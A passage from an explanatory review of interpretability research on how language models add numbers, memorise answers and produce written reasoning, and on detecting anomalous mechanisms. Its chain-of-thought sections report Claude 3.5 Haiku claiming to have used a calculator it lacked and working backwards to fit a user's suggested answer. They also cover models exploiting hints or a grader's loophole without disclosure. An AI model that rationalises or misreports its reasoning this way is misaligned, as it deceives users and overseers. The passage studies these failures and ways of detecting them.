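because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" needs both totals on the left to pass the threshold. At least one total on the right must then pass it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular pairs of digits solve this by adding a step in between. The argument makes it less likely that these features are false memorisation by the transcoder, though it doesn't rule that out.

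### A prediction that failed

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original activations. Doing this to the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer to 98. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would give a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

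The paths still appear to be separate despite this failure, because both wrong answers stayed in the nineties and suppressing the size features didn't affect the last-digit path. The failure does count against the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. If the nine wrong last digits were equally likely, at least one of the two interventions would match that idea by luck 21% of the time. Negative activations also put the model in a state it doesn't normally enter, so its answer may not be a sum at all. These interventions therefore show that the features affect the last digit, but they provide little evidence about the rule that turns two digits into one.

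Swapping one table entry for another tests the rule more directly. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year 1995 for volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. An answer stored for the text "36+59=" would not help the model in either case.

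### Many rules or one method?

Two other research groups explained addition without using transcoders. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right, and that many of them follow simple rules. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules concern digit patterns or remainders, such as whether a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each rule adds a little to the right answer's score, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

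They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. The criterion was fairly loose, since only 60% of the prompts that most activated a neuron had to fit the rule. The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved some of the problems to which the rule applied, partly because several other rules support each answer.

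Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They described the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each period T places the numbers around a circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn from the start and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the circle with period 100, the same addition ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm.

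To test the description, the researchers patched it into GPT-J in place of the real activation for the first number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial, so the model evidently uses the periodic information. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

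The three accounts overlap a great deal. A neuron that responds to sums that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and it also responds to one position on a circle with period 5. Ameisen and colleagues' last-digit features correspond to the circle with period 10, and their size features resemble the range rules. The match is incomplete because some of Ameisen and colleagues' features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a periodic description.

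Researchers mainly disagree about whether the parts amount to an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the field into algorithmic and heuristic camps, but the division may be too sharp. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, from a small exploratory study, that the rule-following neurons may be fragments of circuits that each handle one digit position.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the accounts fit together. The researchers found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help add numbers. These neurons fall into groups by period, and each group computes the sum for its own period. The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

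Patching supports this account. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. The patched model also gave different numbers for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. A stored link from "six months after August" to "February" would not explain these results.

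### General over which sums?

If the related inputs are two-digit sums, a set of narrow rules that together cover them all is a general route. Storing every sum separately would take 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100. Correct answers alone can't distinguish stored sums from computed ones, because a model may have seen nearly every two-digit sum in training. But Ameisen and colleagues found that almost none of the addition features represent the full answer until the last layers, which is hard to reconcile with storing each sum separately.

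The verdict can change when the range gets larger. Two of the papers tested closely related models on different ranges of numbers:

| Model | Numbers from 0 to 99 | Numbers from 0 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 97% |

The first column comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark and the second from Nikankin and colleagues. The larger range may not explain the whole drop, because Kantamneni and Tegmark also included instructions that improved accuracy. Still, GPT-J's method looks fairly general on two-digit numbers but would look shallow on the wider range, while the Llama models handle both ranges.

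Even large commercial models make mistakes when adding much longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Many errors came from lining up the digits wrongly, and many others from "close carries", where a column adds up to 9 or 10 and the model wrongly carries a 1 or fails to carry one.

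Close-carry errors appeared to be largely independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, the chance of getting n of them right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In a sum of two random 100-digit numbers, about 19 columns add up to 9 or 10. A model that got the carry wrong in 2% of these columns would get all of them right only 68% of the time. A two-digit sum rarely has more than one such column, so the same weakness would rarely cause an error there. However, these models write long answers over many tokens, so we can't infer from their errors on long sums how they produce a two-digit sum in one step.

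A model may also use different methods for numbers of different lengths. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a simple formula fitted two models' accuracy on addition but not that of Gemini Pro, whose errors varied erratically with length. The formula did fit when the prompt made Gemini Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure. This is consistent with a change of method, but the evidence is indirect.

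Training may partly explain why large models rely on rules that work over a limited range. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), ordinary training data never required these models to carry systematically. But a small model trained on multiplication problems written in a suitable format developed an explicit representation of the carry.

An analyst could therefore call the route to "95" general for sums of two numbers below 100, without saying whether it also handles longer sums. How general the route is also depends on the format of the question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that neurons in Llama 3 models mostly follow the same kinds of rule whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less consistently for division.

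### A sum that the model had memorised

Unlike these studies, *Reason to Rote* includes sums that the model is known to have memorised. The experimenters trained a four-layer model on 40,000 four-digit sums and gave 5% of them wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the matching digit of the right one, so the model couldn't produce any of its digits by adding correctly. The model learned to add first, and initially gave the right answers even to the sums with wrong labels. Later, it memorised the wrong answers while still adding other numbers correctly.

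One memorised example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the right answer is 7564. The neuron with the most influence on this example normally responds to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this input fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. Its responses to other sums became noisier but kept the same broad pattern. The model had memorised the wrong answer partly by making an exception for this input in a neuron it also used for addition.

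The experimenters then restored activations from before memorisation, one MLP layer at a time. Doing this in the higher layers made the model much less likely to give the memorised answers but had little effect on ordinary sums. This is good evidence that these small changes caused the wrong answers.

Checking which components were active would wrongly suggest that the model computed the memorised answers, because the addition components are active even when it looks an answer up. A readout of the activations would also be misleading. At layer 2, the logit lens recovered the first digit of the correct sum for about half of the memorised examples, even though the model then gave the wrong answer. On 3536 + 4028, the important change was that a neuron became nearly inactive, which a standard attribution graph would not show.

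Ablation can mislead in a similar way. The same paper describes another model trained on two-step questions about fictional people, again with some wrong answers in the training data. Removing the bridge entity from the activations substantially reduced the probability of the memorised answers, though by less than for correct answers to new questions. An investigator who ran only this test could wrongly conclude that the model had worked out a memorised answer. Replacing the bridge entity with another person, like the swap of Texas for California, would be a better test.

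Unlike most investigators of commercial models, the experimenters had a copy of the model from before it memorised the answers, and they knew which answers were wrong. If a model has memorised a correct sum, its addition circuit produces the same answer, so there may be no suppressed neuron to find. The models were also small and trained from scratch, and a large model may store exceptions differently.

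### Guessed text and recalled text

Another way to tell routes apart is to train a classifier on many examples of each. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried this on passages from the training data of the Pythia models. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They divided the memorised passages into "guess", where the beginning makes most of the ending predictable, and "recall", which covers the rest. For example, a list that repeats a pattern could be a guess.

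Small image-recognition networks were trained to sort passages into guessed, recalled and non-memorised, using only the model's attention weights. The lowest F1 score for any class, which combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for an earlier scheme with four classes. Fewer classes make the task easier, but after adjusting for chance the scores are still about 84% and 53%. Attention in the lower layers mattered most for guessed passages, and attention to the few preceding tokens in the last layers mattered most for recalled ones.

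These scores don't show that the classifier identifies how the model produced a passage. The classifier may instead be detecting a property of the passage, since the labels come from how predictable the text is and repetition leaves visible patterns in the attention weights. Dentan and colleagues also chose their three classes because the networks could distinguish them well, and they didn't ablate the attention patterns to see whether the output changed.

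The tests used equal numbers of each class and only one family of models, so accuracy could be quite different with other class proportions or model families. The method would also need major changes to classify sums, because it uses only attention weights, while Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both found that the MLP layers do most of the computation in addition.

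## Answers that come with written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text describes how the model reached its answer, but the description may be wrong, so an investigator has to test it like any other hypothesis.

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 correctly, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer. It described the method people use, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But their graph for "95" in that conversation showed the same two parallel paths as the graph for the shorter prompt. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

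In that conversation the explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have influenced the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, because the model's earlier text is part of the input it uses to generate the rest. An investigator therefore has to establish both whether the reasoning describes the computation that produced it and whether it affects the answer that follows.

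### What a faithful account requires

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four criteria for a faithful account. In one example, a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would change the answer | Someone changes 13 to 16 in the text, and the model still answers 30 |
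| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the stated reasoning | The prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies 32 |
| Completeness | The text discloses every critical cause | The model copies 32 without mentioning the prompt's sum |
| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards of reasoning | The text gives the third side as 16, then uses 13 without correcting itself |

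Completeness doesn't require a sentence for every internal step. Soundness fits less well with the other criteria, and Barez and colleagues themselves say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. When the goal is to find out how a model produced an answer, an accurate report of bad reasoning is more useful than a sound argument the model didn't use.

When a prompt supplies an answer, models often use it without saying so in their written reasoning. In tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using such an answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

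### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three pieces of written reasoning. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, so its written step matched the computation it performed.

In the second, the model had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It gave an answer and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they couldn't rule out a calculation that the graph didn't show. The model might also have used general knowledge to improve its guess, since about 29% of cosines of random angles are above 0.9 or below −0.9, compared with 10% if all values were equally likely.

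The third prompt asked for the same cosine, but the user claimed they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 led to features for 0.8, which the model then gave as the cosine. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. That rounds to 0.8, so even a reader who checked the cosine could have missed that the model had worked backwards.

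Lindsey and colleagues tested the third graph by inhibiting its main groups of features. Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. They also changed the suggested answer. If the user suggests 3, for example, a model working backwards should give 0.6 as the cosine. The model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. When they added suggestions to the square-root problem, the model's responses sometimes included second-guessing, but it still computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the right answer.

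These tests give good evidence for the first and third verdicts. The inhibition tests covered only the backward case, so the verdict that the model was guessing depends mostly on what was missing from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues also chose artificial prompts and had a clear idea of what they would find.

The third graph doesn't show why the model used the suggestion at all. That probably depends on why its attention heads attended to it, which this kind of graph leaves out.

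### Confidence that rises too early

A model that takes its answer from a hint may settle on it before it has written much reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to detect shortcuts in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They tested three settings:

- **Explicit hint.** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the right one.
- **Implicit hint.** The right answer appears without being labelled as a hint, for example as the question's number in maths problems. The model learns to exploit this during training.
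- **Reward bias.** The program that grades answers during training has a loophole. In maths, it accepts any multiple of 5 as well as the right answer.

In the first two settings, a response counts as a shortcut if it fails the hint-removal test described earlier. In the third, it counts as a shortcut if its answer passes the biased grader but fails the original one. Every shortcut in the third setting therefore gives a wrong answer, so only the first two settings test whether the method can detect correct answers reached by a shortcut.

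The method cuts the reasoning off after each step and adds a marker that forces the model to answer. It then measures how concentrated the probabilities for the next token are:

confidence = Σ p · log p

The sum is over every token in the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, confidence is −0.69, and if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, confidence is −0.06. A response gets a high score if confidence is high for much of the reasoning.

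Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two others. One asks GPT-4o to judge the written reasoning. The other, TRACE, samples eight answers at each cut and checks how often the model already passes. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model:

| Task and setting | GPT-4o | TRACE | Early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
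| Maths, implicit hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Maths, reward bias | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, reward bias | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

For comparison, flagging every response would score 0.667 if half of them were shortcuts. The confidence method is useful for models that learned a shortcut in training, but much less useful for explicit hints in code problems. On maths, it is about as accurate as TRACE and takes roughly a tenth of the time.

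A model may be confident in its answer early in its reasoning simply because the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from activations during their reasoning. On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start, well before a model reading the text could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and rose gradually.

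Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, probes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging maths questions, so their maths scores don't measure how often the method would wrongly flag honest answers to easy questions.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to separate these cases directly. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then trained probes to distinguish cases where the model switched to the hinted option from cases where it would have chosen that option anyway. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the full text. But as with other hint-removal tests, the labels can't identify overdetermined answers.

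Their results also show that finding the hint in the activations isn't enough to establish that it influenced the answer. Probes on Qwen-3-8B could recover the hint even when the model's answer didn't follow it. In one test, a probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end.

An answer probe may also detect a word that the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined reasoning in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option before reaching the right one. Just before that mention, one probe identified the wrong option 96.6% of the time, while another identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. In a different test, on Qwen3-8B, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option mentioned. The two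 tests differed in model, task and type of probe, so it's unclear what reversed the result.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this confusion by forcing the model to answer. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point, but its answer might still change if it continued.

### When a written step affects the answer

To find out whether the text influences the answer, an investigator can put a mistake in it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct answers with at least three steps of reasoning, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the mistake:

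| Model | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed mistakes more often on tasks where it was less accurate. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where the share ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The DeepSeek model followed mistakes less often than the others, which Jia and Mu attribute to its training in reasoning.

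The kind of mistake also matters. Wrong numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. Misleading statements did so 6.5% of the time on GSM8K and 18.6% on the harder arithmetic. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of mistake for only 0.8%, but that overall figure doesn't reflect the large gap between the two kinds on the harder arithmetic.

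Some of the labels are unreliable too. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the mistake in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the original labels. The annotators' figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the trend remains but is weaker.

If a model ignores a mistake, it may still have used the correct step in its original reasoning. It could have recalculated the value only because the altered one didn't fit, much as a backup attention head takes over after an ablation. A low percentage in the table therefore shows only that models could often do without a particular step, not that they never used it.

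Probes could partly predict whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow a mistake, but steering mostly failed to change what it did. Jia and Mu added a direction from one of their probes to the residual stream in 11,556 generations. None of the 726 cases in which the model had ignored the mistake changed category. Using eight directions at the strongest setting changed 14 of the 57 cases in which the model had followed the mistake. The probes found signals that correlate with each behaviour but may not cause it.

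Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that written steps are a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks. A model has a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so writing down an intermediate result lets it continue the calculation over later tokens. Jia and Mu's results give this view some support. However, extra tokens can help even without useful content, as the filler did in Greenblatt's tests, so a model may need the extra computation that a step allows without using the step's content.

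A written step can be necessary for the answer and still be part of a misleading account. In the backward case, the model may well have needed the written 0.8 to reach 4 in the next line, but the text left out where the 0.8 came from.

### Tracing an answer over thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one token. After long reasoning, the graph for the answer may show only that the model copied a number from the previous line, not whether it had calculated that number, guessed it or worked backwards from a hint. In the cosine example, the graph for the intermediate result, 0.8, was the informative one.

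The investigator therefore has to go back to the token where the result first appeared and build another graph there, perhaps several times. Each graph has its own errors and gaps, so a long chain of graphs is less certain than any one of them. Methods that trace an answer back to the words of the prompt have a similar problem. According to *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, they assign the intermediate reasoning much of the credit that should go to the prompt.

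Working with sentences instead of tokens makes the task more manageable because, as Bogdan and Macar note, reasoning usually contains 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. A response of 3,000 tokens has about 4.5 million pairs of tokens, but only 11,175 pairs of sentences if it has 150 sentences. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate how much each part of the text affects the probability of later parts, without using the model's activations.

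Such a method could identify the sentence that an answer depends on most, and the investigator could then build a graph for the important token in that sentence. If the sentence contains a number that the model took from a hint, the graph may show this. But the hint could also have determined the answer earlier and shaped the model's whole approach to reach it. The cause would then be spread over many tokens, and no single graph would show all of it.

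## Judging many answers automatically

The tests described so far need an analyst to look at each answer, so nobody could apply them to everything a widely used model writes. A program could first pick out the answers that seem to come from an unusual or shallow mechanism, and the analyst would then examine only those.

### Classifiers trained on attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to find wrong steps in written reasoning. They call the method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification. It uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and builds an attribution graph at the last token of each step. A program then reduces the pruned graph to a list of numbers of three kinds:

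- overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token
- statistics about individual features, such as their activations, their influence and the layers they are in
- the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected and how short a path leads from the prompt to the output

A standard classifier that combines many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong. For Boolean and arithmetic expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a larger language model and a checking program agreed on it. For the GSM8K word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. They also discarded every step after the first mistake, because a later step can calculate correctly from a wrong number.

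| Problems | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC of the graph classifier | AUROC of the best alternative | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.7587 | 0.5881 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.9247 | 0.7645 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.7017 | 0.6255 | 80% |

The alternatives included several measures of the model's confidence and probes on its activations, so the graphs add information. But the graphs' shape contributed the least of the three kinds of number. Leaving it out lowered the arithmetic score only to 0.9089, while leaving out the statistics about individual features lowered it to 0.8831.

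It is also unclear whether the classifier detects the computation that produced a mistake or the mistake's effect on later computation. A graph built at the last token of a step describes how the model computes the next token, and by then the wrong number is already in the text. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph just before the step instead, the arithmetic score was 0.8595. Much of the signal is therefore present before the mistake, but some of the rest may come from the wrong number's effect on the next token.

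When mistakes are rare, a classifier with a high AUROC can still create a lot of wasted work by flagging correct steps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 arithmetic steps are wrong. At the threshold that catches 95% of the mistakes, the classifier flags about 48 wrong steps and about 352 (37%) of the 950 correct ones, so only 12% of the flagged steps are wrong. At the 1.2% error rate in the actual data, that share falls to 3%. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more mistakes.

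The bigger problem for identifying mechanisms is that Zhao and colleagues labelled steps as right or wrong, so a right step reached by a shallow route counts as right. They didn't test whether the classifier could detect such steps, and training on these labels teaches it to treat them like any other right step.

The classifier also transferred poorly between kinds of problem. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.5704 on GSM8K, worse than the best alternative, and after training on Boolean problems it scored 0.4437, worse than guessing. Training on all three sets together brought the scores back to 0.9051 on arithmetic and 0.7062 on GSM8K. Investigators would therefore need labelled examples of the task they are studying.

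Zhao and colleagues used the classifier to correct two mistakes. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the second, −(5 + (4 × 9)), they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model's answer changed from −42 to the correct −41.

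Both features can evidently change the next step. But suppressing a multiplication feature in the last layer should make the model less likely to write a multiplication whatever caused the mistake, so the first case doesn't explain why the model multiplied too early.

### Depth as a sign of a shortcut

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, compared graphs of right and wrong answers that Llama 3 8B Instruct produced this way on three sets of multi-step questions. They merged the features at each token into one node. The graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated in a single token.

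Guo and colleagues interpret the shallower graphs as signs that the model matched the question to similar-looking text without working through it. They trained a neural network on 500 graphs from each set and tested it on another 500, half of them from wrong answers. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right. That is a fairly weak baseline, and testing on equal numbers of right and wrong answers hides the base-rate problem.

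To test their diagnosis, they changed the model's attention on 667 questions that came with both relevant and irrelevant passages. They strengthened attention within the question, weakened early attention to the passages, and strengthened the question's later influence on the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 correct answers. This supports the idea that the model had relied too heavily on the passages.

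Guo and colleagues call the wrong answers "unfaithful", but the labels came from another language model that judged only whether each answer was correct, so the network predicts only that judgment. A correct answer can come from a shallow graph, and a long path isn't necessarily a general route. Longer texts also allow longer paths, so a comparison of depth should account for text length.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing between routes. It has a language model score each graph for several properties, including multi-step reasoning. The multi-step reasoning score should be high if the answer depends on a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output, such as Texas in the Dallas example, or if the graph contains a real chain of steps. It should be low if the graph shows only a direct association.

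This judge can't correct errors in the graph. If a cross-layer transcoder has omitted the Texas step, or if someone has put the Texas features in a "Dallas" group, the judge will report a direct association where the model took two steps. It could repeat this error on thousands of similar prompts.

### Whether mechanisms fall into natural groups

Sorting answers would be easier if their graphs fell into a few obvious groups. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups among the failures of a small Qwen3 model on standard benchmarks. For each failure, they found the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a right answer. They then traced the logit difference between the two tokens back through the layers, using a relevance method instead of transcoders.

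In 23 of the failures, the influence of the prompt's tokens didn't explain the mistake, so Tan and colleagues examined the graphs. They first grouped these failures by how the preference for the wrong token built up across layers, which gave clusters of 13, 7 and 3. They then grouped them by where the preference came from, such as earlier words or the marker at the start of the text. The two groupings agreed about as much as expected by chance, scoring −0.004 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings.

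A sample of 23 is too small to show that natural groups don't exist. These graphs also treat the whole activation at each token and layer as one node, which probably hides differences between mechanisms. Still, the result suggests that the groups an analyst finds may depend on which property of the graph they choose to measure.

The groups are clearer when all the prompts come from one task. Franco and colleagues, whose two clusters of Mary-and-John circuits in GPT-2 appeared earlier, used a method called ACC++ that traces why each attention head attended where it did. Leaving aside details such as position encoding, a head's attention score is

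score = Σ s(k) · (x · u(k)) · (v(k) · y)

Here x is the residual stream at the position that receives information, and y is the residual stream at the position the information comes from. The head's weights determine the paired directions u(k) and v(k) and their strengths s(k). Because x and y are sums of earlier components' outputs, the score splits into contributions from each component along each direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals.

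ACC++ estimates how much each signal adds to the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of competing tokens. It then removes the strongest signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose an attention head gives two names scores of 2 and 0, so the first name gets a weight of 0.88. If the score of 2 comes from signals worth 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, removing the first lowers the weight to 0.62, and removing the second lowers it to 0.52. With a threshold of 0.6, the explanation consists of those two signals.

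The trace starts at the components that affect the answer directly and works backwards through the heads. It needs only one forward pass, meaning one ordinary run of the model, with no patching and no transcoders. This makes it practical for large numbers of prompts. Franco and colleagues prepared 3,000 versions of the Mary-and-John task and traced those that each of three models answered correctly. They compared circuits with the Jaccard distance:

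distance = 1 − (signals in both circuits) / (signals in either circuit)

Two circuits with 60 signals each, 40 of them shared, have 80 distinct signals between them and a distance of 0.5. GPT-2's two clusters followed the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's circuits divided mainly by wording, such as "working at the" and "commuting to the". Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide sharply by name order or wording.

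For GPT-2, the signals suggest that the model uses different cues depending on whether the right name comes first or second. When it comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, whereas when it comes first, the model relies on more general cues about repeated structure. One of the heads that copy the name to the output takes part in both circuits but receives very different signals in each.

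Different clusters can reflect the same mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues studied copying in Pythia, they found that the typical circuits for two of the wordings mostly used the same heads in the same way on different words. The signals are also harder to describe in Gemma, the largest model, where automatically written descriptions passed a statistical test for only 31% of signals, compared with 63% in GPT-2.

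Grouping reduces the work because an analyst can study one typical circuit from each group. It doesn't show which group, if any, used a shallow route. To find out, the analyst would need to test related inputs on which one group's mechanism should fail. ACC++ explains attention, so it would leave out much of a calculation that takes place in the MLP layers, as addition does.

### Flagging answers produced for a different reason

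Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a set of answers the investigator trusts. It flags a new answer if the mechanism that produced it is unlike the one that produced the trusted answers. The investigator doesn't have to understand either mechanism.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems safe, proposed this in 2022. The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a diamond in a vault. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

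ARC's plan is to collect cases in which the diamond really did stay in the vault and find an explanation for the model's predictions on them. The investigator then checks whether that explanation also covers a new prediction. If f(x) measures how strongly the model predicts a safe diamond on input x, and f̄ is its average on the trusted cases, the question is how much of

f(x) − f̄

the normal explanation accounts for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary input.

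One of ARC's examples is a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It might answer "yes" because it classifies the first statement as true or because it classifies the second as true. A good detector given only examples of the first case should flag the second.

ARC acknowledged that the proposal has a large gap because nobody had an adequate definition of an "explanation". Without one, researchers have no agreed test of whether a model gave an answer for a different reason. Those who build detectors therefore have to measure something else that they hope will change when the mechanism does.

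Even with a definition, the investigator would have to decide how common a mechanism must be to count as normal. ARC suggests setting a limit on the share of trusted cases that might have a bad explanation. Suppose the two-step route produced 99% of a trusted set of answers about capitals and stored completions produced the other 1%. With a limit of 2%, the two-step route explains enough of the set, so a new answer from a stored completion gets flagged. With a limit of 0.5%, the explanation must also include stored completions, so the same answer passes.

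This rule flags rare mechanisms whether they are good or bad. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence that stops a thief could look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras. Similarly, a detector trained only on shallow answers might flag the first answer a model really works out.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

Testing a detector requires a model with two known ways of answering. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on several kinds of question. The models learned to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob.

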